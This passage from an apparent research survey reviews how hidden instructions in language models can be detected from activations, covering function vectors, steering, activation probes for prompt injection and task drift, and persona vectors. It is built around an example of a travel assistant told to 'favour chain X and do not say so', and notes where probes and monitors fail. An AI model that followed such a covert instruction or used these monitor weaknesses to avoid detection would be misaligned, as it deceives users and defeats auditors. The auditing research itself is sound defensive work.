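A function vector is the same for every query, but an operation might need a slightly different change to the activations for each input. Averaging over inputs would then lose the part that varies. Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, tested input-specific changes in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct.

The experiment used three sets of 16 symbols: the numbers 0 to 15, the letters a to p, and four-digit binary strings. The operations were "next", "previous" and "mirror", which swaps the first symbol with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on. For each symbol x, Shan took the difference between the activations h under two operations, A and B:

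Δ(x) = h(B, x) − h(A, x)

Shan then added this difference to the activation for a symbol from another set, five places further along. For example, Shan took the difference between "previous" and "next" for the number 3 and added it while the model processed a prompt for the letter after "i". If the difference carries the change of operation, the model's output should shift from "j" towards "h".

Shan chose 36 candidates in advance, each combining a prompt wording, a pair of symbol sets and a change of operation. A candidate had to pass two rounds of testing, and only one did. It combined one of the prompt wordings with numbers and letters as the symbol sets and a change from "next" to "previous".

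The model could not perform many of the underlying tasks well enough to test, so one success in 36 is a better result than it sounds. Twelve candidates qualified in the first round and five passed, while six qualified in the second and three passed.

The controls for the successful candidate are more informative. Shan measured how far each intervention moved the model's preference from the answer for A toward the answer for B. A score of 0 means the preference didn't move, and 1 means it matched the preference in an ordinary run with B.

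| Added to the activation | Average movement |
|---|---|
| Difference for the correct change of operation | 0.55 |
| Difference for a wrong change of operation | 0.29 |
| Random vector of the same length | 0.03 |

Only about half of the effect is specific to this change, because the other half remained when Shan added the difference for the wrong operation. The specific part was 0.37 in one direction of transfer and 0.16 in the other. Comparing with random vectors instead makes nearly the whole effect appear to come from the operation.

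Shan's result is some evidence that differences computed separately for each input can transfer an operation from one set of symbols to another. The result does not show that these differences work better than a fixed vector, because the controls did not include the average difference over all inputs.

The evidence is also limited because it comes from one author, who tested one model and recorded the plan privately instead of in a public registry. Shan repeated the test with different software and got the same numbers. This makes a programming error less likely, but it is not an independent replication.

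### What a library should document

Shan's wrong-operation control and the month margin both test a vector against a plausible alternative. A library needs the same kind of evidence for its entries, since an auditor usually has to choose between tasks that look alike. For each entry, it should record:

- the exact model version, extraction recipe, layer, token position, heads and injection strength
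- the demonstrations, including the number of distinct inputs per prompt and any other rule that fits them
- accuracy with the vector for each type of query, alongside accuracy with demonstrations
- the margin against each plausible rival task, on queries where the two tasks give different answers
- the similarity between the entry and vectors for other tasks
- tasks for which the recipe gave no working vector

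Comparing the entries with each other shows how much of a high score comes from components they share. In *the imposters among us function vectors that ace every check*, one shared component made up 80–95% of the twelve shift vectors, so a close match with one of them might show only that the task involves shifting months.

The same researchers compared two thresholds for calling a score better than chance, one from running each test on random data of the right shape and one from running it on the real vectors with their shift labels shuffled. The random-data threshold was about 150 times lower than the shuffled-label threshold in two tests and 100 times higher in another. The shuffled-label threshold is the better baseline for a library because shuffling keeps whatever the real vectors have in common and removes only the link between vector and task.

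For the entry "cheapest hotel first", the auditor would write comparisons with many different hotels in which chain X is often not the cheapest. They would then inject the vector into 100 new queries in which a rival hotel is cheaper than chain X. If the cheapest hotel came first in 70 answers and chain X in 15, the margin would be +0.55 and the label would look right. If the numbers were reversed, the auditor would have to relabel the entry.

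A match with the tested entry would then be evidence for "cheapest first" over "chain X first", but not over an alternative the auditor had not tested, such as "hotels that pay commission first".

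## Do instructions leave the same vector as examples?

Most of the vectors discussed so far come from examples, but the hidden line in the travel assistant's prompt, "favour chain X and do not say so", is an instruction. Most of the evidence suggests that an instruction and a set of examples for the same task produce different vectors, so an auditor may not be able to recognise instructions using a library built from examples. Instructions do produce vectors that make a model perform the task, but these vectors come largely from different attention heads. Even rewriting the examples as a multiple-choice quiz can change the vector's direction almost completely.

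### Extracting a function vector from an instruction

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, adapted the method of Todd and colleagues to instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". The original method scores each head by restoring its usual output in a prompt with shuffled answers. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so the researchers needed other text that fills the same space without giving away the task. They tried three kinds, each close to the real instruction in length and in the probability the model assigns to it:

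| Replacement text | Where it came from | Example for "Create an opposing term" |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | Sampled from the model | "cabbage(path_info ===" |
| Ordinary prose | Wikipedia articles | "In normal gas exchange" |
| Another task's instruction | The instructions for the other tasks | "Provide the plural version" |

Davidson and colleagues tested 12 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 50 word tasks, nearly all from the original function-vector study. They gave a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, examples of each task, and it generated a few hundred candidate instructions, some short and some longer. They kept the five that worked best at each length. They averaged the head scores over all three kinds of replacement text because the choice made little difference to which heads scored highest. Otherwise they followed the original method, using the top 20 heads and injecting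 the vector a third of the way through the model.

In the best models, the vector raised accuracy on zero-shot prompts from below 20% to above 50%. Davidson and colleagues were surprised that it worked so well, because people can word an instruction in many ways and they had expected the task information to be too spread out for a few heads to capture. Still, the vector did not match the instruction itself. These are the accuracies without any injection in the four models they studied most closely:

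| Model | Query alone | Five best instructions | Ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 15% | 71% | 75% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 11% | 83% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 13% | 77% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 8% | 85% | 85% |

Adding the vector a third of the way through the model helped the base version of Llama 3.1 8B much less than it helped the others, apparently because that was the wrong layer for it. An auditor who tried only that layer might conclude that instructions leave no usable vector in this model.

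### Mostly different attention heads

Davidson and colleagues compared the top 20 heads for instructions with the top 20 for demonstrations. Only seven heads were on both lists in the two Llama 3.2 3B models, and four in the two Llama 3.1 8B models. For the heads on both lists, the average outputs under instructions and demonstrations were more alike in later layers.

They also tested each set of heads on the other kind of prompt. The table gives the average change in the probability of the correct answer for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B:

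| How the researchers chose the heads | Effect on demonstration prompts | Effect on instruction prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With demonstrations | 0.0147 | 0.0019 |
| With instructions | 0.0037 | 0.0067 |

This is a problem for an auditor who uses public example-based tasks to find the important heads and then reads the same heads in a recorded run of the travel assistant. On instruction prompts, the heads chosen with examples had only 28% of the effect of those chosen with instructions. The auditor would do better to use written instructions to choose the heads.

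The researchers also built mixed vectors from the heads found with one kind of prompt and those heads' average outputs on the other kind. Every mixed vector did worse than the vectors whose heads and outputs came from the same kind of prompt. The loss was mostly smaller when they combined instruction heads with demonstration outputs than when they did the reverse. Control vectors built from unrelated heads or from the lowest-scoring heads did no better than no vector at all.

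Davidson and colleagues take the asymmetry as evidence that learning from demonstrations is more basic to language models, and that following instructions uses heads with a minor role in learning from demonstrations. The mixed vectors support this more clearly than the scores in the table do. Instruction heads have a larger effect on demonstrations (0.0037) than demonstration heads have on instructions (0.0019), but the strongest heads for demonstrations also have larger effects than the strongest heads for instructions. As a share of the strongest heads' effect on the same kind of prompt, the two effects are similar, at 25% and 28%.

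The 20 strongest demonstration heads had, on average, two to five times the effect of the 20 strongest instruction heads, depending on the model. The difference was smaller among the top 100 heads, which suggests that the influence of instructions is spread over more of the network. A vector built from a few heads will therefore tend to miss more of an instruction than of a set of examples.

Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, as expected if they held different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from making a larger change to the activations.

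### The role of instruction training

Demonstration vectors already worked in base models, which have learned only to continue text, but instruction vectors worked much better after developers trained the models further to follow instructions. Davidson and colleagues traced this change in OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Instruction vectors improved after training on example responses and again after training on preferences between responses. A final stage of reinforcement learning made little difference.

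Instruction tuning did not seem to rebuild the demonstration heads. Base and instruction-tuned versions had the same number of shared heads, and those heads' outputs were no more alike after tuning. The heads that mattered only for instructions were several layers deeper than the demonstration heads in base models, but at almost the same depth as them after tuning.

Base models could nevertheless use the vectors. When the researchers extracted an instruction vector from a trained model and added it to the base version, accuracy rose nearly to the trained model's level in three models. The exceptions were the Llama 3.2 models, where the vector did little or slightly reduced accuracy.

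Davidson and colleagues warn that this dependence on the form of the prompt will make it hard to identify or monitor tasks in natural settings. They mention role prompts, prompts that combine several forms, and deliberately obscured tasks. They also say their results can't rule out a common representation that function vectors miss. They did not test Hendel and colleagues' task vectors, for example.

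### The layout of the examples matters too

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, used only demonstrations but varied how the prompt presented them. They tested seven relations, including antonyms, plurals, and causes and effects, in three formats: open-ended in English, open-ended in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice in English. An open-ended prompt contained pairs such as "stationary" and "moving", while a multiple-choice prompt listed four words and the model had to give the letter of the right one. They used two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen 2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

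The function vectors grouped by prompt layout rather than by relation. For the same relation, the vector from open-ended prompts was nearly perpendicular to the vector from multiple-choice prompts. Vectors from the same type of layout had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B. Multiple-choice vectors still grouped together when the model had to answer with the word itself, so the need to answer with a letter does not explain the grouping.

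An auditor who builds library entries from quiz questions and compares them with activations from a chat could therefore learn more about how quizzes differ from chats than about the task.

### Concept vectors

Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads whose outputs depend on the relation and not on the layout. Their method, representational similarity analysis, comes from neuroscience. For each head, they calculated the cosine similarity between its outputs for every pair of their 1,050 prompts. They labelled each pair 1 if both prompts showed the same relation and 0 if not, and measured how well the similarities followed the labels:

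score(j) = ρ(similarities in head j, same-relation labels)

Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is close to 1 when the pairs with the label 1 are also the most similar pairs. A small invented example with four prompts and two heads shows how it works:

| Pair of prompts | Label | Similarity in head A | Similarity in head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open-ended, antonym quiz | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
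| Plural open-ended, plural quiz | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Antonym open-ended, plural open-ended | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Antonym quiz, plural quiz | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Antonym open-ended, plural quiz | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Antonym quiz, plural open-ended | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Head A scores 0.83 because the two pairs with the same relation are its most similar pairs. Head B scores 0 because it responds to the layout. The concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads. Unlike the causal test for function vectors, this method doesn't measure whether a head affects the answer.

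The two methods chose almost entirely different heads, though in similar layers. Their top five heads did not overlap in any model, and their top 20 shared between zero and four. Concept vectors also depended somewhat on layout. Their average similarity within a layout type was 0.55 in Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 0.90 for function vectors.

To compare what the vectors do, Opiełka and colleagues wrote ambiguous prompts with three examples of one relation followed by two translations from English to French. With antonyms as the first relation and "salty" as the query, Llama 3.1 70B gave the beginning of the French word for "salty" a probability of 49% and "sweet" only 2%. The researchers then added antonym vectors from each layout. The table shows the token whose probability rose most, with the rise in percentage points:

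| Layout the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The French function vector led the model towards a French antonym ("su" begins "sucré"), and the multiple-choice vector made it open a bracket, as if to give an answer letter. The concept vectors favoured "sweet" every time. In a similar test with Spanish prompts, concept vectors from English examples made the model produce Spanish antonyms, so they carried something closer to "antonym" than to "English antonym".

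Across all the tests, function vectors had larger effects when the layouts matched, while concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects. Concept vectors could strengthen a task that the prompt already showed, but they did almost nothing on zero-shot prompts.

That weakness matters less to an auditor who wants to recognise a task than to someone who wants to control a model. A library of concept vectors might still match when the live system uses a different layout. But a head that represents "antonym" without causing the model to produce one may also respond to a task that the prompt merely mentions. For example, the concept vector for "never favour chain X" in the travel assistant's prompt might look much like the one for "favour chain X". Opiełka and colleagues did not test instructions, so this risk is a guess.

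### How a vector can work when its direction is wrong

Nadaf's results seem to conflict with this. Besides asking whether answers were readable in the activations, that study tested whether a vector extracted with one wording works on another. Each of the 12 tasks had eight wordings, such as "The capital of France is", "capital(France) =" and "What is the capital of France?". Nadaf extracted a vector with each wording and injected it into prompts with the other seven. These are some of the results for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B:

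| Task | No vector | Vector from the same wording | Vector from another wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Country to capital | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| English to Spanish | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Past tense | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Plural | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Upper case | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.35 |

Most vectors worked almost as well on a new wording. The main exception was translation into Spanish, whose vector added 27 percentage points on the original wording but only 10 on the others. Vectors transferred no better between two wordings of the same style, such as two questions, than between wordings of different styles.

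Accuracy depended more on the wording a vector was extracted from than on how well that wording matched the one it was tested on. For antonyms, accuracy on the same wording ranged from 0.10 for "X has the opposite meaning of" to 0.92 for "Given the word X, the antonym is". Vectors that did poorly on their own wording also did poorly on the others. Similarity between vectors was a poor predictor of transfer. After Nadaf controlled for task, similarity explained at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variation in accuracy.

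The two studies differ less than they appear to, because Nadaf varied only the wording of open-ended prompts, a much smaller change than turning them into a quiz. Nadaf also subtracted the average activation on zero-shot prompts with the same wording, which should remove some of the wording's contribution.

Nadaf's test also has a weakness, because every wording names the task. The target prompt already includes the instruction to give a capital or a plural before anyone injects a vector. A vector might therefore transfer well without carrying the task, if it only made the model answer immediately, in one word. Injecting another task's vector into the same prompts, as Shan did in the experiment with numbers and letters, would help determine whether the vector carries the task.

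It is nevertheless quite possible for vectors with very different directions to have the same effect. Suppose the later layers decide whether to give an antonym from a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, with weights w. Adding a vector v then changes that sum by:

change = w · v

Anything in v that is perpendicular to w makes no difference to the sum, but it still counts towards cosine similarity. Let w be (1, 0, 0), so that only the first number affects the task, while the other two reflect the layout:

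| Vector | Similarity to the first vector | Change in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms, open-ended: (1, 4, 0) | 1.00 | +1 |
| Antonyms, multiple choice: (1, 0, 4) | 0.06 | +1 |
| Synonyms, open-ended: (−1, 4, 0) | 0.88 | −1 |

The two antonym vectors are almost perpendicular, but they push the model equally hard towards an antonym. The synonym vector pushes the other way, yet an auditor who matched vectors by similarity would pair it with the open-ended antonym vector. Injecting the vectors would give the right answer in all three cases, because the numbers that distort the similarity comparison don't affect the later layers.

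Layout still has some effect in real models, as the French word and the opening bracket show. Transfer can also work better in one direction than in the other. When Opiełka and colleagues took head outputs from multiple-choice prompts and put them into open-ended English prompts with scrambled examples, the strongest head raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.23 on average. In the opposite direction, the figure was only 0.02. An auditor can reduce this problem by injecting the vector into prompts with the same layout as the recorded run.

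For matching, the auditor should build the library in the live system's format, using the same chat layout and writing each candidate task as an instruction in the system prompt. If the operator might have used sample comparisons instead, the auditor should also add a second entry for each task, built from examples. Subtracting the average activation for that layout should also help. In the example above, it would remove the 4 that the open-ended vectors share.

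### Vectors for format, length and particular words

The tasks so far ask for a word or two. System prompts more often set conditions on a whole reply, such as its language or length. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, extracted vectors for instructions of this kind. They paired requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with the same request plus "ensuring the output is valid JSON". Then they averaged the difference in the residual stream at the last token of the input:

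v = (1/N) × Σ (x⁺ − x)

Here x⁺ is the activation with the instruction, x is the activation without it, and N is the number of pairs. The method uses the whole residual stream and selects no heads, so the resulting vector is not strictly a function vector.

The researchers added the vector at one layer and at every token of the reply. For format instructions, they added just enough to bring the activation along the vector's direction to its typical level in prompts that contain the instruction. If that level is 5 and the current level is 2, they add 3.

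The experiment tested four models with up to 9 billion parameters on instructions whose results a program can check. When the prompt contained no format instruction, the models met the requirement by accident about 10% of the time. Adding the vector raised this to about 30%, still far below the 60–90% they reached with the written instruction.

Stolfo and colleagues also compared activations directly in Phi-3, one of the models. Two different questions with the instruction "answer in Urdu" had more similar activations than the same question with and without it. The instruction "wrap the answer in quotation marks" left a weaker but still visible trace. A subtle preference for one hotel chain may well be closer to the quotation-mark case, since it leaves most of the reply nearly unchanged.

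Projecting the vectors onto the vocabulary gave words related to many of the instructions. The JSON vector gave "json", the lower-case vector gave "lower", and the Urdu vector gave "Pakistan" and "Islam" instead of the language's name.

To control length, the researchers extracted one general vector for short answers and varied its strength. Phi-3's outline for a film went from 15 sentences without the vector to three at a strength of 20 and one at 40. An auditor could probably recognise "be brief" from such a vector, but probably couldn't tell "at most three sentences" from "at most four".

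Averaging can also remove the most important detail. One instruction told the model to finish with a particular sentence, which differed from prompt to prompt. The vector for this instruction rarely worked, and Stolfo and colleagues think that averaging over different sentences removed the one each prompt needed. Similarly, a library entry averaged over "favour chain X", "favour chain Y" and "favour chain Z" might represent favouritism in general, but would not identify the favoured chain. The auditor would need a separate entry for each chain. This may be practical, since the researchers needed only 20 examples to build a vector for including a particular word.

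They also steered Phi-3 with two instructions at once, such as writing in lower case and leaving out a word, by adding the two vectors at different layers. Compliance with both instructions improved. They did not try to separate two instructions in one recorded activation, which is a harder problem.

### Prohibitions

Operators often tell a system what not to do. The hidden notes in WhatsApp's help pages told the chatbot not to recommend a regulator, and the travel assistant's prompt ends with "do not say so". Prohibitions caused the most surprising failure in Stolfo and colleagues' experiments.

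Researchers extracted vectors from instructions such as "ensure the word *step* does not appear in the answer". Projecting these vectors onto the vocabulary gave the forbidden word a high score, and adding them to the model's activations made the model more likely to use it. The researchers then extracted a vector from an instruction to include the word and subtracted it, which made the word less frequent.

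This could lead an auditor to conclude the opposite of the truth. Suppose a support chatbot has a secret instruction not to mention the regulator, and an auditor extracts a vector from it. Projection gives "regulator", and a clean copy of the model mentions the regulator more often when the auditor injects the vector. The auditor might conclude that the operator had told the chatbot to recommend complaining. They should also compare the real chatbot's replies with those of the clean copy. If the clean copy sometimes mentions the regulator without any injection and the real chatbot never does, the instruction is more likely to be a ban. The vector would still be useful, because the auditor would know from it which word to look for.

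*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* tested a related ability, recognising what a negative sentence negates, in two small models, GPT-J and Qwen3 4B. The sentences came from online reviews. In "I do not call customer service often", for example, one task was to find the negative word, "not", and the other was to find the part it applies to, "call customer service often". The prompts for both tasks contained ten demonstrations and no instructions.

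On the first task, GPT-J reached about 90% accuracy and Qwen about 80% with a function vector or a task vector in place of demonstrations, counting only sentences that the model got right with demonstrations. On the second task, accuracy ranged from 0% to 50%, depending on the model, the type of vector and the form of the answer. Task vectors did better than function vectors on this task, possibly because they overwrite the existing activation instead of adding to it.

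If the same held for prohibitions, an auditor might be able to tell that a prompt forbids something but not what it forbids. But this evidence is indirect. The second task usually needs an answer of several words, which is hard for a single vector anyway, and labelling negation in someone else's sentence is different from obeying a ban. The results of Stolfo and colleagues point the other way, since their vectors revealed the forbidden word but not the ban.

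### What these experiments leave out of a real system prompt

Taken together, the studies cover short instructions for simple word tasks and a few checkable rules for longer replies. Several ordinary features of a system prompt remain untested:

- **Length and distance.** Most of the longer instructions in the study by Davidson and colleagues had at most 64 tokens, and they came directly before the query. A system prompt can run to several pages and stand many messages before the user's latest question.
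- **One line among many.** None of these studies tried to find a single instruction in a prompt that also sets a role, a tone and a list of rules.
- **Preferences.** The tasks had a correct answer or a format that a program could check. "Favour chain X" changes the choice between answers that are all acceptable.
- **Secrecy.** No experiment included an instruction to hide another instruction, such as "do not say so".
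- **Conditions.** The closest evidence is the "dog" or "cat" rule that Thavarasa and Sukumar studied, which is much simpler than "if the guest is travelling for work".
- **Roles.** Davidson and colleagues name role prompts as an open case. Researchers have extracted "persona vectors" for character traits, but a role in a system prompt usually combines traits with duties.
- **Larger models.** Davidson and colleagues and Stolfo and colleagues extracted instruction vectors only from models with up to 9 billion parameters. Opiełka and colleagues went up to 72 billion, but only with demonstrations.

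## Can a departure from the declared task be detected without naming the new one?

Matching a vector to a library works only if the auditor thought of the right instruction beforehand. Without a guess, the auditor can still check whether the travel assistant's activations look the way they should under the declared prompt. If they don't, the auditor knows something has changed and can then try to name it.

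Researchers have tested versions of this check on instructions hidden in web pages and emails, with very good results. There is much less evidence on how well it works for hidden system prompts.

### Subtracting the declared run

The auditor takes the activation recorded in the live system for a user message q. They then run a clean copy of the model on the declared prompt with the same message, and subtract:

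Δ(q) = h(observed, q) − h(declared, q)

Both activations come from the same layer and token, such as the last token before the reply. If the declared prompt and the user's message were the whole input, Δ would be zero apart from small rounding errors. Any larger difference would prove that the prompt, the weights or the software differed from what the operator declared, but it wouldn't show which.

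A live system seldom runs on the declared prompt alone. The operator's software may add the date, the customer's past bookings and the current hotel listings. If the auditor has to fill these in with invented data, honest runs will differ from the declared run too. The auditor therefore needs to measure the ordinary variation first, by running the declared prompt many times with harmless changes. For each number i in the activation, they calculate the mean difference mᵢ and its standard deviation sᵢ, and then score the observed run:

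D² = Σ ((Δᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ)²

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and honest differences average zero, with standard deviations of 5 and 0.1. An honest difference of (5, 0) gives D = 1. A difference of (0, 1) caused by a hidden instruction gives D = 10, although it is only a fifth as long. An auditor who looked only at the length of Δ would miss it. In a real model the numbers also vary together, and estimating how takes a great many honest runs, so training a probe on examples is often easier.

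A high score means only that the run is unlike the honest runs the auditor tried. Several harmless things could cause that:

| Confounder | Harmless cause in the travel assistant | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Length | An extra paragraph about cancellation rules | Add harmless text of various lengths to the declared prompt |
| Wording | The operator tidied up the prompt after declaring it | Run several paraphrases of the declared prompt |
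| Topic | Live customers ask about business trips more often | Use the same user messages in both runs |
| User data | Names, past bookings, loyalty status | Insert the same data, or invented data of the same kind |

Topic is the easiest to control. Length and wording are harder because the auditor doesn't know what the live prompt looks like. Averaging over many queries doesn't help with length or wording, because it only reduces differences that vary from customer to customer, and an extra paragraph in the prompt is there on every query.

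### Instructions hidden in outside text

The comparison comes from research on prompt injection, in which a document contains an instruction that the user never gave. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise an email that contains an instruction to do something else. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) call any resulting departure from the user's task "task drift". They tried to detect it from activations, without a list of the tasks that might appear.

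They ran the model on the user's request alone and saved the activations at the last token. Then they ran it on the request followed by the document, saved the activations again and subtracted:

Δ = h(request + document) − h(request)

A clean document also changes the activations, so the researchers trained a linear probe to distinguish that change from the one caused by an added instruction. The training data had 418,110 clean examples and the same number with an added instruction. The test data had 31,134 of each, with a different mix of documents and requests. Its added instructions included programming tasks, harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), none of which appeared in the training data.

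The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for probes at three depths. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen example with an added instruction scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Model | Layer 0 | Layer 15 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0.724 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.701 | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.738 | 0.989 | 0.994 |
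| Phi-3 14B | 0.616 | 0.989 | 0.993 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.829 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.668 | 0.994 | 0.990 |

In these runs, the researchers wrapped the input in a template that asked the model to list the requests it was about to carry out. A live travel assistant's input would not include that question, but an auditor may not need the template. Without it, linear probes on Mistral 7B still scored at least 0.995 at every layer tested except layer 0.

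Abdelnabi and colleagues also trained a small network E that turns activations into points, so that distance measures drift. It learned from sets of three: a request alone (r), the request with a clean document (c), and a request with a document that contains an added instruction (p). Training reduces this quantity whenever it is above zero:

loss = |E(r) − E(c)|² − |E(r) − E(p)|² + 0.3

The network therefore learns to put clean documents closer to the request than the others, by a margin of at least 0.3. With the best range of layers, its AUC was 0.983 to 0.994 in the five models with reported results. The network was more sensitive to the choice of layers than the linear probe was, and its AUC in Llama 3 70B fell to 0.833 with layers 32 to 47.

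Researchers can track the distance word by word. In documents with an added instruction, it began to rise where the instruction started and kept rising as the model read on. In the example they plotted without an added instruction, it fluctuated at a lower level.

### What the drift probes respond to

A probe with an AUC of 0.99 might be detecting a new task or just an abrupt change of subject. Abdelnabi and colleagues report near-perfect detection even when the added question was about the same paragraph as the user's question. However, the five scores they give for that test are identical to those for a separate translation test, so one set may be a copying error.

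Another of their controls is more convincing. They rewrote the clean documents to include the same questions in ordinary prose, such as "you may be wondering" followed by a question and its answer. In Phi-3 3.8B, the probes at layers 0 and 7 could barely tell these from documents with a real instruction, with AUCs of 0.618 and 0.577. From layer 15 onwards, the AUC was at least 0.989. The later layers therefore distinguish a question the model should answer from one that the text merely mentions.

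Ordinary conversations caused more trouble. The researchers asked Mixtral to summarise 1,000 logs of real chats, which contain many users' requests to a chatbot. They varied how firmly the prompt told the model to ignore those requests.

| Document | Average distance from the request |
|---|---|
| Clean text | 0.55 |
| Text with an added instruction | 1.57 |
| Chat log, no warning | 1.15 |
| Chat log, told not to follow instructions in it | 1.03 |
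| Chat log, told more forcefully | 0.54 |

When no warning was given, harmless chat logs were closer to the documents with an added instruction than to clean text. An auditor who tuned a threshold on encyclopedia paragraphs and applied it to customer chats could get many false alarms. Abdelnabi and colleagues read the fall from 1.15 to 0.54 as a sign that the distance reflects which instructions the model is likely to act on. But they also found similar distances whether or not the model carried out the added instruction, so the distance doesn't reliably show whether the model obeyed it.

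The probes also lost some accuracy on a harder private test set, which had longer documents, several languages and subtler phrasing. In Phi-3 14B, the AUC fell from 0.996 on the public test set to 0.934 on the private one, then rose to 0.989 after retraining on similar data.

It is risky to apply these numbers to the travel assistant. In a prompt-injection test, the model reads a trusted request first, so the auditor can take a clean baseline from the same run. A line in the system prompt is there from the start, so the auditor has to reconstruct the baseline from the declared prompt, which introduces confounders.

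The other difference is where the instruction appears. An instruction in the middle of an email is out of place, and the probe may partly be detecting that. Abdelnabi and colleagues say it is unclear what their probes capture, and that detection in early layers may mean the probes respond to structural features of the text. "Favour chain X" would not be out of place in a system prompt, where instructions belong. An auditor would probably have to train a new probe on system prompts, some with harmless additions and some with task-changing ones.

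### The same signal in agents and much larger models

Since 2024, developers have given models tools to search, read files and send messages over many steps. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether activations still show the presence of an injected instruction in these longer runs, using eight open models from Qwen3.5 2B to the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3. Nearly all the other evidence on reading tasks from activations comes from models less than a thirtieth the size of Kimi K3.

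Before each step, the researchers recorded the residual stream near the marker that opens the assistant's turn, when the model had read everything but written nothing. They labelled the step positive if the latest tool result contained an injected instruction. The probe was a weighted sum of the activation's numbers:

score = w · h + b

Unlike Abdelnabi and colleagues, they did not subtract an earlier activation.

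The researchers trained each probe on eight of the 92 combinations of system prompt, working environment and type of injection, and tested it on 16 others in which all three elements were new. At the best layer, the AUC was between 0.934 and 0.979 across the eight models, compared with averages of 0.46 to 0.59 for random directions. Kimi K3 reached 0.977. These figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the best layer using the same test data. The best layer was different in each model, as early as layer 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5 9B and halfway through in GLM-5.2.

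The probes needed little training data. With 256 examples, a probe on Qwen3 8B had an AUC of 0.909 on the new combinations. Probes trained on small sets had a larger gap between training and test scores, which suggests that they relied partly on accidental features of the examples. A probe trained only on English runs scored 0.940 on Chinese ones.

Dong and colleagues labelled what the model had read rather than what it did. The probes often gave a clear signal even when the model followed the injected instruction. With a hidden system prompt, such probes would show that the line about chain X is present, but not whether it has changed any rankings.

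To find out what the signal means, they also compared probe scores with the model's preference between paired statements about its situation. The scores tracked a statement that a prompt-injection risk was present in some models, and more practical cues in others, such as a tool result that seemed to contain malicious instructions. If the signal is largely about suspicious text, it may not appear for the travel assistant, because instructions from its own operator would not look suspicious.

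Auditors without access to a model's activations may be able to detect injections by running its transcripts through a second model. Dong and colleagues gave Qwen3 8B transcripts from the other models, and Qwen3 8B's probe detected injections about as well as each model's own probe did. This works because the transcripts contain the injected text. A customer's transcript from the travel assistant would not include the system prompt, so a second model would not have the relevant text.

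### Persona vectors

Another approach is to measure the activations along directions with a known meaning. The auditor doesn't have to guess the exact instruction, only the kind of behaviour it might cause. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced such directions for character traits in 2025, under the name "persona vectors". *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which uses them to audit open models for 53 traits, gives the formula:

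v = mean of h(x) over replies that show the trait − mean of h(x) over replies that do not

Here h(x) is the average residual-stream activation at one layer over all the tokens of reply x. The replies come from contrasting system prompts. To get an empathy vector, for instance, researchers tell the model to answer people's problems with compassion in one set of runs and with detachment in the other. A second model rates the replies so researchers can discard those that don't show the intended trait. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used this procedure to map 240 traits, with five pairs of system prompts per trait.

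Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, applied the method to system prompts before the model had written anything. They built a tool that shows people who design their own chatbots what personality to expect. It takes the activation a at the last token of the system prompt and measures how far it extends in the direction of the persona vector:

s = (a · v) / |v|

If a is (3, 4) and v is (0, 2), then s = 8/2 = 4. The researchers also rescaled these scores to make different traits comparable.

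To check the scores, they had another model write 25 system prompts for each trait, asking for it at levels from 1 to 5. They then calculated R², the share of the variation in scores that the requested level accounts for:

| Trait | R² |
|---|---|
| Empathy, sociality, formality, humour, toxicity | 0.73–0.90 |
| Sycophancy, encouragement | 0.56–0.57 |
| Hallucination (making things up) | 0.34 |

These results are promising but don't show that the score predicts the chatbot's behaviour, because the researchers compared the score with what the prompt asked for, not with the replies. They also chose the layer that gave the highest average R² on prompts of this kind. A high R² across five levels can come largely from the difference between the lowest and highest levels. An operator's one-line change to an otherwise identical prompt is more like the step from level 3 to level 4, which is harder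 to detect.

Karny and colleagues also found two of the confounders from the table above. Scores were larger in magnitude for shorter prompts, even when the content was equivalent, and were stable only for complete, properly punctuated sentences. A hidden line makes a prompt longer, so it could change the score for every trait without changing any of those traits in the replies.

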